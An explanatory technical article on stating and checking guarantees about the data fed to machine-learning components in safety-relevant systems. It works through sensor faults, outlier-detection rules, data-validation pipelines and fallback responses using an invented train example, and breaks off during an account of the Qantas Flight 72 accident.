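# Input-Data Guarantees for Machine-Learning Components in Safety-Relevant Systems

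## Learned components and the data they receive

Engineers build a learned component of a system by fitting a model to data instead of writing rules. Such components classify road signs for cars, forecast wind turbine output and flag machinery that is about to fail. Most accept any numbers in the right format and return an answer, even if the numbers describe nothing real. A system that acts on the answer therefore depends on the incoming data as much as on the model. Drawing on their work at Google, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) warn in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that errors in the data can cancel the model's gains in speed or accuracy.

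An input-data guarantee is a way of managing a learned component's dependence on the data it receives. It consists of a stated, checkable condition on that data, the rate at which the condition may fail, and what happens when it does.

This example uses an invented train and invented figures. The train has eight coaches, each with four axles, and each axle has two bearings, which makes 64 bearings in total. A bearing that loses its lubrication can heat up until the axle fails. Two temperature sensors on the housing of every bearing send a reading every ten seconds. A learned predictor takes the last ten minutes of those readings, along with wheel speed, load and outside temperature, and returns the estimated probability that the bearing will pass 120 °C within 15 minutes. If that probability exceeds 0.3, a separate control function warns the driver and limits the train's speed.

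### From the bearing to the driver's cab

A sensor reading can go wrong before any electronics are involved. A temperature sensor that has worked loose from a bearing may accurately measure the air beside it instead. On aircraft, ice or rain can clog the pitot tube used to measure airspeed, and the vane that measures the angle of the oncoming air can stick. *Fault Detection and Classification of Aerospace Sensors* (2022) models both as sensor faults. Readings that were accurate at installation can also drift as the sensor ages.

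The number then travels along a cable and across a network. A cable that detaches and immediately reattaches produces a spike. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) simulates some of the spikes in its catalogue of seven sensor faults this way. Networks delay or lose readings, and some devices fill a gap by repeating the last value.

Next, preprocessing code converts units, aligns time stamps, averages duplicate sensors and fills gaps. Like any program, it can contain bugs, and *Jenga*, which describes a software framework for studying data errors, lists such bugs as one cause of the bad inputs that models receive in service. Suppose that one of the two sensors on a bearing fails and its software returns −1 as an error code, while the other sensor reads 71 °C. The preprocessing code averages the two values and passes 35 °C to the model, which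 is a healthy temperature for a running bearing. The model returns a low probability, and the control function takes no action.

The table shows nine faults applied to the same five readings from the invented train. The bearing is warming by 1 °C every ten seconds, and the true values are 71, 72, 73, 74 and 75 °C.

| Fault | Meaning | What reaches the model (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No reading arrives | 71, 72, –, –, 75 |
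| Late | Readings arrive after a delay, in this case 50 seconds | 66, 67, 68, 69, 70 |
| Stuck | The value stays constant while the world changes | 71, 71, 71, 71, 71 |
| Spiking | The value jumps briefly | 71, 72, 310, 74, 75 |
| Drifting | The error grows slowly (much speeded up in this row) | 71, 71.5, 72, 72.5, 73 |
| Noisy | Readings scatter more than they should | 68, 77, 70, 79, 71 |
| Miscalibrated | The offset or scale is wrong, in this case 8 °C too low | 63, 64, 65, 66, 67 |
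| Wrong unit | The code treats Celsius readings as Fahrenheit and converts them | 21.7, 22.2, 22.8, 23.3, 23.9 |
| Wrongly time-stamped | The value is right and its time is wrong | 71 to 75, paired with the wheel speed of two minutes earlier |

A range check of −40 to 200 °C would catch the spike, and a count of readings would catch the gap. The faults in the other seven rows would pass both checks. *Tureis* (2026), a study of smart-home sensors, separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it running but producing incorrect data, and notes that a stuck value can lie inside the expected range. A faulty value (one that misrepresents the world) is therefore often not an outlier (one far from the other values or from what engineers expected). The unit error is the most dangerous fault in the table, because a bearing at 120 °C would appear to be at only 49 °C.

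### What a learned component adds to the problem

All of these faults can also do damage in systems without machine learning. A fixed rule that triggers an alarm above 100 °C would also not trigger it at a reading of 49 °C. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on systems that contain learned models, lists incorrect assumptions, unforeseen interactions and use outside the specified conditions among the general reasons why a system made of reliable components can still be unsafe.

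The effect of a sensor error is harder to work out beforehand for the learned predictor than for the fixed rule. If a sensor reads 8 °C low, the rule fires at a true 108 °C instead of 100 °C, which is clear from the rule itself. The effect of the same error on the learned predictor depends on speed, load and the preceding ten minutes, and engineers can usually determine it only by testing.

Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*. Using forecasting models for four real data sets, they injected eight kinds of fault into the input history, one at a time, and left the true future values unchanged. Their score divides the mean squared error under a fault by the error on clean data, so a score of 2 means the error doubled. Accuracy on clean data was a poor predictor of robustness. On freeway traffic data, a model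 named PatchTST had the lowest clean error of those compared but the second-largest degradation. The most harmful faults also varied with the task. When the models forecast all seven quantities recorded at an electricity transformer, missing or stuck data did the most harm. When they forecast only the transformer's oil temperature, the task closest to the bearing example, distorted values did more harm than missing or stuck data for all seven models at the longer of the two forecast horizons. The faults were synthetic, and Windmann and colleagues warn that the scores cannot be used to certify safety or set operating limits.

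Many models return a confidence score with each answer. Using a low score to detect input that makes no sense requires at least that the scores be calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Classifiers commonly produce their scores with the softmax function, which exponentiates the raw outputs and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. The resulting scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that this calculation does not ensure that they are calibrated.

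A model's confidence becomes less reliable when its inputs are bad. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) corrupted the text, images and sound given to four models that process all three. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 5.83 to 10.54 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers given with high confidence rose from 17.08% to 31.53%. Those models rated their own confidence as low, medium or high, so the figures may not carry over to numerical scores. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on two kinds of bad input that reduced accuracy equally. Visible corruption of the pictures lowered confidence by 17.3 points on average, while unfamiliar subtypes of a known category, such as a dog breed absent from training, lowered it by only 9.9. An alarm threshold tuned on blurred pictures would therefore miss many failures caused by unfamiliar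 subtypes. Neither study used temperature readings, but there is little reason to expect confidence to be more reliable there, because a sensor stuck at 71 °C can give the same readings as a working sensor on a healthy bearing at a steady speed.

A developer also cannot provide a complete list of the inputs that the component can handle. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers a full specification of correct outputs infeasible for all but the most trivial applications. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, the training examples replace the written specification. They are always incomplete, since nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the hope that correct outputs vary smoothly, so that an input between two training examples has a correct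 output between theirs. For example, the invented train's records might cover heavy loads in winter and light loads in summer, but not a heavy load in a heatwave.

### Training, testing and operation

The harm a data error does depends on whether it occurs in training, testing or operation. An error in the training data becomes part of the model and affects every later output. An error in the test data doesn't change the model, but it makes the measured failure rate wrong. An error in operational data affects the outputs computed from that data. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) calls for test data produced independently of the training data, and describes the data gathered in operation as typically partial and imperfect.

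Suppose an engineer cleans the invented train's archive before training, deleting spikes and skipping every stretch with a gap, and then draws the test data from the same cleaned archive. The predictor will score well on the test, but it will first receive data with a gap when it is in service on a moving train.

Errors in one day's data can also carry over into later models. Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems* describes an outage at Google in which a data request began to fail for some cases and returned the error code −1. The field held integers, so −1 was a valid value and nothing looked wrong. Google retrained the model daily on the previous day's data, and the model soon learned −1 as a normal value.

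### Assumption, requirement, check and guarantee

A developer who cannot list every acceptable input can at least state the operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions for which engineers designed a system or component. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system designed for freeways in daytime and good weather. For the invented predictor, the ODD might be outside temperatures from −25 to 40 °C, speeds up to 160 km/h and two named types of bearing. An ODD describes operating conditions, whereas an input-data guarantee describes the data, so either can be violated while the other holds. For example, a sensor can get stuck while conditions are within the ODD, or correctly report a temperature of −35 °C, which is outside it. Recognising that a system has left its ODD is also difficult, because the detector may itself contain a learned component that makes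 mistakes.

Within the ODD, a condition on the data can be assumed, required, checked or guaranteed. One example is the condition that the newest temperature reading is at most 30 seconds old. This is an assumption if the predictor works only with fresh readings and nobody has undertaken to supply them. It becomes a requirement once the developer writes it into the interface document as something the data must satisfy. Code that compares each time stamp with the clock is a check, which detects stale data but does not oblige anyone to act on the result. The condition becomes a guarantee when somebody undertakes that it will hold, says how often it may fail, and arranges what happens when it does.

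Assumptions about data often go unstated. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) extracted 423 assumptions (conditions that an analysis presupposes) from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems. Only 8.5% of the labels they assigned to these assumptions concerned sensing or perception, even though safety claims in many of the papers depend on measurement. Li and colleagues suspect that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted.

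Burton also uses "assumption" in the broad sense when he writes down the contract for a learned component:

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

For every input i that satisfies the assumptions A, the output M(i) must satisfy the conditions G. Nobody can prove this for all inputs of a realistic system, so Burton replaces it with a rate, requiring that an agreed share of the outputs for inputs that satisfy A also satisfy G. Neither version restricts the outputs for inputs that violate A. Suppose the hypothetical predictor satisfies G in 99.9% of the ten-minute windows that satisfy A, and one window in 200 violates A. In the worst case, the output is wrong in every window that violates A, and the total error rate is 0.5% + 0.995 × 0.1%, or about 0.6%. Windows that violate A then account for five-sixths of the errors, so improving the predictor on inputs that satisfy A could remove at most the remaining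 sixth.

### The five parts of a guarantee

A usable guarantee specifies a quantity, a condition, a permitted failure rate, a time limit and a response to a violation. A guarantee for a single bearing on the invented train could read as follows.

1. Quantity: the readings from each of the bearing's two temperature sensors over the last ten minutes.
2. Condition: the newest reading from each sensor is at most 30 seconds old, and at least 54 of the 60 expected readings from each have arrived.
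3. Permitted failure rate: at most one ten-minute window in 1,000 violates the condition.
4. Time limit: a monitor, which is a check that runs during operation and accepts or rejects data, flags a violation within ten seconds.
5. Response: the control function disregards the predictor for that bearing, applies a fixed alarm at 100 °C to whatever fresh readings remain, and informs the driver. If neither sensor delivers, it limits the train's speed. Such a response is a fallback.

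In an 18-hour day the 64 bearings produce 6,912 windows, and the permitted rate allows the fallback to take over in about seven of them. A crew can handle seven, but with seventy, drivers would learn to ignore the message. The time limit matters because the failing bearing in the table warms by 6 °C a minute. It warms by 1 °C during a ten-second delay and would warm by 30 °C during a five-minute one.

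Zech and David (2026), in *Model-Driven Data Contracts for Digital Twin Services*, write similar clauses for a building's energy forecast. Occupancy data must be 90% complete over 15 minutes and at most 5 minutes old, and weather data must be at most 15 minutes old. If these conditions hold, the forecast should be at least 95% accurate. Each clause is easy to check automatically because it either passes or fails on a single run of the service, but a safety engineer also needs to know how often it may fail.

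A stuck sensor that sent sixty identical readings on time would satisfy the bearing guarantee. Accuracy therefore needs a separate guarantee, which is harder to write because nobody knows the true temperature during a journey. That guarantee has to rely on comparison with the second sensor instead.

### Who promises what to whom

The sensor supplier can promise the integrator, the company that assembles the train's systems, an accuracy of ±2 °C for five years if fitters mount the sensor as instructed. The integrator is responsible for everything between the sensor and the model, including delays, units, time stamps and error codes. On that basis, the model developer can promise a failure rate for the predictor's outputs. The operator must recalibrate the sensors, tell the other parties about any change of sensor type and keep the train within its ODD.

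These promises have to be compatible. The sensor on the invented train sends a reading every ten seconds and the network adds at most fifteen, so the newest reading is never more than 25 seconds old and the 30-second requirement holds. If the integrator later installs a gateway that saves bandwidth by sending readings in one-minute batches, the system no longer meets the requirement, even though every device works as designed. Zech and David trace such failures to a division of labour. The people who understand a model's assumptions are often not the people who produce and deliver its data, and the service may keep running on stale inputs. In the Google outage, too, the model's team did not own the code that generated the data.

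*CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating how safely a learned component performs in a given situation, explicitly treats the guarantee of one component as evidence for the assumptions of the next. So far its evaluation covers only single components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that a contract of this kind documents what a component expects but is not in itself a formal guarantee, so someone still has to show that its clauses hold.

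Developers show this in the safety argument, a structured case, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument divides one broad claim into narrower ones until tests, measurements or analysis can support each one. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, takes this approach and calls for evidence and reasoning behind every safety claim. An input-data guarantee provides one of the narrower claims. On the invented train, the claim that the predictor receives fresh readings would rest on measured network delays and on tests in which engineers unplug sensors and time the monitor's response. A week of delay measurements from June would be weak evidence about delays in January.

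## What an outlier is and which rules detect one

A guarantee that readings arrive on time does not cover their values. Suppose a bearing-temperature sensor on the invented train sends seven readings within a minute: 60, 61, 61, 62, 62, 63 and 180 °C. The last is an outlier because it is far from the other six. It may be faulty, meaning that it misstates the bearing's temperature, or it may be a rare valid value, which is unusual but correct. A faulty reading can also be close to the others, so neither property implies the other.

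| | Outlier | Not an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Misreports the bearing | A loose cable produces a spike of 310 °C | A stuck sensor repeats 71 °C while the bearing heats up |
| Reports the bearing correctly | A burning bearing reads 180 °C | A healthy bearing reads 62 °C |

An outlier can be a correct measurement, as a well-known example from astronomy shows. In *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017) plot the temperature and brightness of 47 stars in one cluster. Four giant stars lie so far from the rest that the ordinary regression line slopes the wrong way. Their measurements are correct, but the giants belong to a different population. Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend investigating such points before considering whether to delete them.

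### Categories from aviation

Aviation engineers define unusual data by comparing it with the ODD instead of with the other readings. The categories below come from Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, and are also meant for a forthcoming industry standard. Their example is a learned component for takeoff whose ODD covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four-tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Takeoff data from below sea level are scarce, so the model inside the component covers only altitudes of 0 feet and above. The last column applies each category to the invented train.

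| Category | Meaning | Takeoff model | Invented train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge case | One parameter is at its permitted limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet | 40 °C outside, at medium speed |
| Corner case | Several parameters are at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet | 40 °C outside, at 160 km/h |
| Outlier | The data point lies outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet | A correct −35 °C outside |
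| Inlier | An error has moved the data point into the ODD | 20,000 feet, wrongly scaled to 2,000 | 120 °C, wrongly converted to 49 °C |
| Novelty | The point lies inside the ODD only because the ODD omits a parameter | A normal Mach number in unusually warm air | A new grease that makes healthy bearings run hotter |

Some corner cases cannot occur, and Kaakai and colleagues count them as outliers. For example, Mach 0 at 15,000 feet is within the speed and altitude limits, but no runway exists at that altitude. A point's category also depends on which part of the system the engineer is considering. Mach 0.1 at 0 feet is an edge case for the model but an ordinary point for the component around it, whose altitude range extends below sea level.

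An outlier in this sense need not be rare. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so a component whose requirements overlooked them would treat routine flights as outliers. The requirements would then be wrong, so Kaakai and colleagues want engineers to review outliers from service and extend the ODD where necessary.

Inliers and novelties are harder to deal with than outliers because both pass a check against the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing dissimilar sources to guard against inliers. They argue that a monitor may be unable to detect novelties at all, because if engineers had known which parameter set those data apart, they would have included it in the ODD.

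### Checks with fixed limits

The simplest rules need only a description of a valid record or a few limits from an engineer. In the table, xₜ is the newest reading and xₜ₋₁ is the one before it.

| Rule | Condition for passing | Limit on the invented train | A fault that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and schema | xₜ is present, numeric and correctly time-stamped | None needed | An error code of −1 |
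| Physical range | a ≤ xₜ ≤ b | −40 to 200 °C | Celsius readings converted as if they were Fahrenheit |
| Rate of change | xₜ differs from xₜ₋₁ by at most r | 5 °C in ten seconds | Slow drift |
| Stuck value | The last k readings span at least ε | 0.1 °C over 30 readings | A loose sensor that follows the air temperature |

Oceanographers apply similar checks to sensors that they leave unattended for months. The US Integrated Ocean Observing System's manual for water-level sensors (IOOS, 2021) requires syntax and range tests and strongly recommends spike and rate-of-change tests.

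A range check with a limit of 200 °C admits many faulty values, but a limit of 120 °C would reject every correct reading from a burning bearing. *Quality Control*, a page from the Ocean Observatories Initiative (OOI), describes using two sets of limits to avoid this problem. A value outside the sensor vendor's range fails, while limits chosen by the operator can also mark a value as suspect or of interest. With an operator's limit of 110 °C, the reading of 180 °C would be suspect but would not fail.

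A rate-of-change limit catches the jump from 63 to 180 °C, but if the sensor then stays at 180 °C, every later reading passes. The rule can also flag a correct reading after a brief spike. In the sequence 72, 310, 74, it flags both the 310 and the correct 74, which differs from its predecessor by 236 °C. A common alternative compares each reading with the average of its two neighbours, but this requires waiting for the next reading, which takes ten seconds on the train. The software package described in ODWGtools' *real time quality control* returns only "pass" or "fail" for gaps in the data and only "pass" or "suspect" for rates of change. This makes sense because a gap is unambiguous, while a rapid change may be real.

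The stuck-value rule depends on the sensor's resolution. A sensor that rounds to whole degrees can repeat a reading such as 62 °C for several minutes on a healthy bearing, and can repeat one value all night on a parked train. A longer window reduces these false alarms but delays detection of a sensor that is actually stuck, and thirty readings already take about five minutes.

### The three-standard-deviation rule

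Statistical rules take their limits from the data. The most familiar one computes a z-score,

z = (x − x̄)/s,

where x̄ is the mean of n readings and s their sample standard deviation, √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(n − 1)). It flags a reading whose z-score is above 3 or below −3. If the readings follow a normal distribution, Statistics By Jim puts the chance of exceeding this limit at 0.0027, or about 1 in 370. The 128 sensors on the invented train send 829,440 readings in an 18-hour day, so even with every sensor working perfectly, about 2,240 of them would trigger the rule.

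Yet the rule passes the reading of 180 °C. The mean of the seven readings is 78.4 and their standard deviation 44.8, which gives

z = (180 − 78.4)/44.8 = 2.27.

A reading of 1,800 °C would also score 2.27. The outlier pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, and together these effects put a ceiling on the score. To see why, let d be the distance of one reading from the mean. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the other n − 1 deviations add up to −d. Their squares add up to at least d²/(n − 1), the value they reach when those readings are all equal. The sum of all n squares is therefore at least

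d² + d²/(n − 1) = d²n/(n − 1).

Dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root gives s ≥ d√n/(n − 1), and hence

d/s ≤ (n − 1)/√n.

The largest possible z-score, calculated with the sample standard deviation, is 2.27 for seven readings, 2.85 for ten and 3.02 for eleven, so a limit of three can never flag a reading in a sample of ten or fewer, however extreme it is.

Outliers can distort the estimates used to detect them and so escape detection, which statisticians call masking. The distortion can also make good values look like outliers, which is called swamping. Rousseeuw and Hubert demonstrate masking with five measurements of a length, one of which has a misplaced decimal point and reads 63.1 instead of 6.31. Its z-score is only 1.79, while the highest z-score in the correct data is 1.41.

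With longer samples, the ceiling is no longer a practical problem, but masking still is. For example, a full ten-minute window might contain 60 readings from a bearing that stays at about 62 °C, then jumps to 180 °C and remains there. After five hot readings, each scores about 3.3 and the rule flags them all. The sixth lowers the score of every hot reading to just under 3, so the alarm stops after a minute although the sensor still reads 180 °C.

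One remedy for a single outlier is to leave the suspect reading out of the calculation. The other six readings have a mean of 61.5 and a standard deviation of 1.05, so 180 °C is about 113 standard deviations above the mean. But if the 63 had also been a 180, leaving out one hot reading would keep the other in the sample, and the distance would drop to 2.04 standard deviations. Another remedy is Grubbs' test, which adjusts the limit to the sample size. For seven readings and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the limit is about 2.02, so the test flags 180 °C. *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, from the US standards institute NIST, restricts the test to a single outlier in roughly normal data and names other tests for cases where more are suspected.

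A third remedy is to take the mean and standard deviation from past data. *QC Tests & Thresholds*, from Canada's Centre for Marine Applied Research (CMAR), sets limits for each calendar month at the historical mean plus or minus three standard deviations. New readings don't affect these limits, but spurious values in the historical data can distort them. CMAR notes that OOI uses a more complex calculation for this reason.

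### Measuring from the median

The median is the middle value of the sorted readings, and changing one reading from 63 to 180 leaves it at 62. Rousseeuw and Hubert compare estimates by their breakdown value, the smallest proportion of the data whose replacement can move the estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing a single value is enough for the mean and the standard deviation, so their breakdown value is effectively 0% in a large sample. The median has a breakdown value of about 50%, the highest possible, because the good data must form a majority.

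The median-based rule, which engineers often call the Hampel identifier, replaces both parts of the z-score:

score = (x − median)/MAD, with MAD = 1.4826 × the median of |xᵢ − median|.

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. The factor 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. In the bearing example, the distances from 62 are 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 118. Their median is 1, so the MAD is 1.48, and the reading of 180 °C scores 118/1.48, or about 80. Iglewicz and Hoaglin, in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, recommend a limit of 3.5, while Rousseeuw and Hubert use 2.5. Both limits flag this reading and the value with the misplaced decimal point, which scores 1,277.5.

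With the 60-reading window, the rule keeps flagging the hot readings until they make up half the window, which takes five minutes instead of one. After that, the median moves to 180 °C, and the rule starts flagging the earlier, cooler readings.

On clean, normally distributed data, the median varies more from sample to sample than the mean does. Rounding can also make the median absolute deviation (MAD) zero, as when six readings are 62 °C and the seventh is 63 °C. The score for 63 °C is then infinite. Engineers can prevent this by setting a minimum for the MAD, such as 1 °C.

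Slow changes pass the rule because the median moves with them. For example, if a bearing warms by 1 °C every ten seconds and has just reached 75 °C, its last seven readings run from 69 to 75 °C. The median is 72 and the MAD is 2.97, so the newest reading scores only 1.0. These readings should pass, because the learned predictor needs to receive them. However, the rule also wrongly passes readings from a sensor that drifts by half a degree a day.

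### Distance in several dimensions

Sometimes each number in a record is ordinary and only the combination is strange. Suppose healthy bearings on the invented train average 60 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C, speed averages 100 km/h with a standard deviation of 30 km/h, and the correlation between temperature and speed is 0.9. A reading of 75 °C at 40 km/h is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean temperature and 2 below the mean speed. Separate limits of three standard deviations would accept both values, even though a bearing should not be that warm at that speed.

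The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For a record x with several quantities it is

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ holds the means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the quantities vary and how they vary together. For two quantities with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ, this becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − ρ²).

The record of 75 °C at 40 km/h has a distance of 7.8. At 145 km/h, where a warm bearing is normal, the same temperature has a distance of 1.5. A common cutoff is the distance within which 97.5% of normally distributed data fall, which is 2.72 for two quantities.

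On a train, the rule does not show whether a bearing is hot or the speed reading is faulty, since both can produce the same distance. It also accepts readings from a sensor stuck at 75 °C for as long as the train runs at 145 km/h. When the train brakes from 145 to 40 km/h, the bearing takes time to cool, so the rule could raise a false alarm at every station.

Masking also occurs in data with several dimensions. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot body weight against brain weight for 28 animal species, three of them dinosaurs with heavy bodies and small brains. With the ordinary mean and covariance, the dinosaurs stretch the region of normal values so far that they lie near its boundary. The minimum covariance determinant method avoids this by searching for a subset of a chosen size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which roughly means the most tightly packed subset. It computes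 the mean and covariance from that subset, and the dinosaurs then stand out. The method works best with more than five data points per dimension. An image has thousands of dimensions, and Rousseeuw and Hubert turn to other methods above about 20.

### How production pipelines state and learn the rules

Large online companies apply such rules to tables with billions of rows, too many to inspect by hand. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes Amazon's system, in which developers write "unit tests" for data, like the small automatic tests programmers write for code. A developer declares what should hold, and the software computes the statistics needed to check it.

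One example is the viewing log of a video service. Every record must have a customer number, viewing must start before it ends, and the priority field may contain only two values. In the sample output, only 83.3% of the records satisfy the priority rule, so that test fails. Other tests compare a new batch of data with earlier ones. If the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from its past mean, the system issues a warning. If it is more than four away, the system reports an error.

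Writing hundreds of such rules by hand is slow, so the system also suggests rules from existing data. If a column has no missing values in the sample, the system proposes that the column must be complete. If some values are missing, it estimates a confidence interval for the share of values present and proposes the lower end as the minimum. For a numeric column, it can propose the observed range, and for a column with few distinct values, the set of observed values.

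Rules learned this way depend on what the archive contains. Suppose the invented train's records contain no burning bearing and run from 18 to 84 °C. The suggested range would then reject every reading from the first bearing to burn. If the archive contained −1 as an error code, the suggested range would start at −1 and accept the code. Because the suggestions may not hold for future data, Schelter and colleagues leave it to people to select and confirm them.

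Google takes a similar approach. The data-validation tool for its machine-learning library TensorFlow infers a schema, which describes the expected columns, types and values. According to TensorFlow's guide, the tool uses cautious heuristics to avoid fitting the schema too closely to one data set. The guide strongly advises developers to review the result. When new data violate the schema, the developer can either correct the data or, if the change is legitimate, such as a valid new entry in a category, update the schema (TensorFlow, 2018). The developer therefore has to judge whether a value is faulty or rare but valid.

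People can also weaken the checks. *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems* (Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2021) describes engineers who declare numeric columns as text so that the pipeline stops less often, since almost any value is valid text. Others fill gaps with valid-looking values, which often pass the later checks for correctness and consistency. The on-call engineer has to get a broken pipeline running again, and the problems caused by a looser check appear only later, if at all.

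Biessmann and colleagues also note that most of these checks ignore the model. An alarm may concern a column the model doesn't use, while a change too small to trigger any rule may completely alter the model's output. They consider human audits among the most reliable forms of validation but too expensive to apply everywhere. False alarms also use up scarce human attention. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for reducing them at a large technology company. In the case study, the method improved precision, the share of alarms that point to real problems, by an average factor of 2.1 over an earlier method.

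### A fault or a fire

Both the rate-of-change rule and the median-based rule flag the reading of 180 °C. A loose cable or a burning bearing could explain it. The cable seems more likely, since a heavy steel housing is unlikely to warm by 117 °C in ten seconds. But the sensor may have worked loose earlier and measured the warm air beside the bearing until a jolt pressed it back against the housing. In that case 180 °C is the only correct reading, and the six that agree with one another are faulty, even though statistical rules treat the majority as the standard.

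Waiting for more readings is of limited help, because each one takes another ten seconds and the cause may still be unclear. A return to 63 °C suggests a brief electrical fault, but a loose sensor may also have lost contact again. Readings that stay at 180 °C are as consistent with a fire as with a stuck sensor.

The operator also cannot rely on past frequencies to identify the cause of a jump. Suppose the operator's records for a year show 402 such jumps, 400 from faults and two from burning bearings. A rule that always assumed a fault would be right in 99.5% of cases but would miss both fires. CMAR's *QC Overview* distinguishes, where it can, flagged values that are probably "Suspect" from those that are "Of Interest", and asks users to inspect the records before discarding anything. But an inspector who had only the seven temperatures could not reliably tell a cable fault from a fire,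 because both can produce identical numbers. The inspector would need evidence from outside this feed, such as a reading from the second sensor on the same housing.

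## What to do with a value that has been flagged

An inspector may need hours to find out whether a reading of 180 °C came from a loose cable or a burning bearing. The predictor on the invented train needs some input in the meantime, so engineers have to decide beforehand what the software does with a flagged value. In the table, a bearing warms from 71 to 75 °C in steps of 1 °C, and a spike changes the third reading from 73 to 310 °C.

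| Response | What the model receives (°C) | When it works | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the value | 71, 72, –, 74, 75 | The gap is short and the model accepts gaps | Code closes the gap, and the bearing seems to warm by 2 °C in one step |
| Clamp it to a limit | 71, 72, 200, 74, 75 | The true value is close to the limit | The model still receives an extreme value |
| Hold the last good value | 71, 72, 72, 74, 75 | The fault ends before the true value changes much | The held value grows old |
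| Substitute an estimate | 71, 72, 73, 74, 75 | The bearing behaves as the estimate predicts | An estimate based on healthy bearings hides a failing one |
| Switch to the second sensor | 71, 72, 73, 74, 75 | The second sensor is healthy, however long the fault lasts | Both sensors are faulty |
| Mark it as invalid and pass it on | 71, 72, 310 (invalid), 74, 75 | The developer trained the model with such marks | The model ignores the mark |
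| Stop using the predictor | Nothing | The fallback can cope until the fault ends | False flags keep switching the predictor off |

Holding the last value does little harm during a spike, since 72 °C is only 1 °C too low. If the sensor stays faulty for five minutes, the error grows to 30 °C, and the software's output looks like that of a stuck sensor, which is harder to detect than a spiking one. Extending the trend would give the correct 73 °C and stay correct as long as the bearing kept warming at the same rate. But if the bearing stopped warming when the fault began, the estimate would be 30 °C too high after five minutes.

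An estimate based on other bearings can remain usable for longer. But if the other seven bearings on the coach are at 62 °C, the estimate for the eighth will also be about 62 °C, even if that bearing is on fire. The model would then receive a healthy bearing's temperature in exactly the case the predictor is meant to detect.

Dropping a flagged value can mean replacing it with another. Many models need a number in every position, so other code fills the gap, perhaps with zero or an average, and nobody may have considered how that number affects the model's output. The developer should include the same replacement in the training data that the software uses in operation.

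Stopping the predictor avoids all these problems but can make it much less available. Even with every sensor working, the three-standard-deviation rule would raise about 35 false flags per bearing each day. If each flag made the predictor unusable for the ten-minute window containing it, the predictor would be out of service in about 30 of a bearing's 108 daily windows. The availability cost is the share of cases that a monitor rejected but the component would have handled correctly.

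Engineers can combine responses. For example, the software might hold a value for 20 seconds, then switch to the second sensor, and stop using the predictor if that sensor is faulty too. This requires rules for when to move from one response to the next and when to start using a source again. A flaw in such a rule contributed to an airliner accident in 2008.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 twice pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. The flight control computers that commanded these movements contained no learned component, but their input checks were of the same kind that engineers place in front of learned components. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to the way these checks handled repeated spikes from a single source.

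The aircraft had three sources for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing can stall if this angle is too large, so the computers lower the nose when it gets too high. For most quantities they used the median of three sources. For the angle of attack this was risky, because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, sensors 2 and 3 could be wrong in the same way and outvote a correct sensor 1. Something similar happened on a test flight in December 1991, and Airbus redesigned the rules as follows:

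- The computers normally used the average of sources 1 and 2 and limited how fast it could change.
- They compared all three sources with the median 25 times a second. If source 1 or 2 deviated by more than a threshold, they held the last valid average for 1.2 seconds.
- If a source deviated for more than one second, they rejected it for the rest of the flight and used the other two.
- When the hold ended, they accepted the current average of sources 1 and 2 once, without limiting its rate of change or checking it against the median.

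Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could use an old value during a manoeuvre. The software therefore had to take a new value before it could start another hold. These rules handled a single spike, a value that jumped and stayed wrong, and a value that drifted steadily away. They failed if a second spike was present when the hold ended.

Two minutes before the first pitch-down, the data unit behind source 1 began sending spikes in many quantities. It probably produced them by attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another. Each value also carried a mark to show whether it was valid. The unit marked some of its other data as invalid but sent the faulty angles of attack as valid. Airbus later reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with these values:

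| Time since the first spike began | Source 1 | Source 2 | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Less than 1 second, spike over | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
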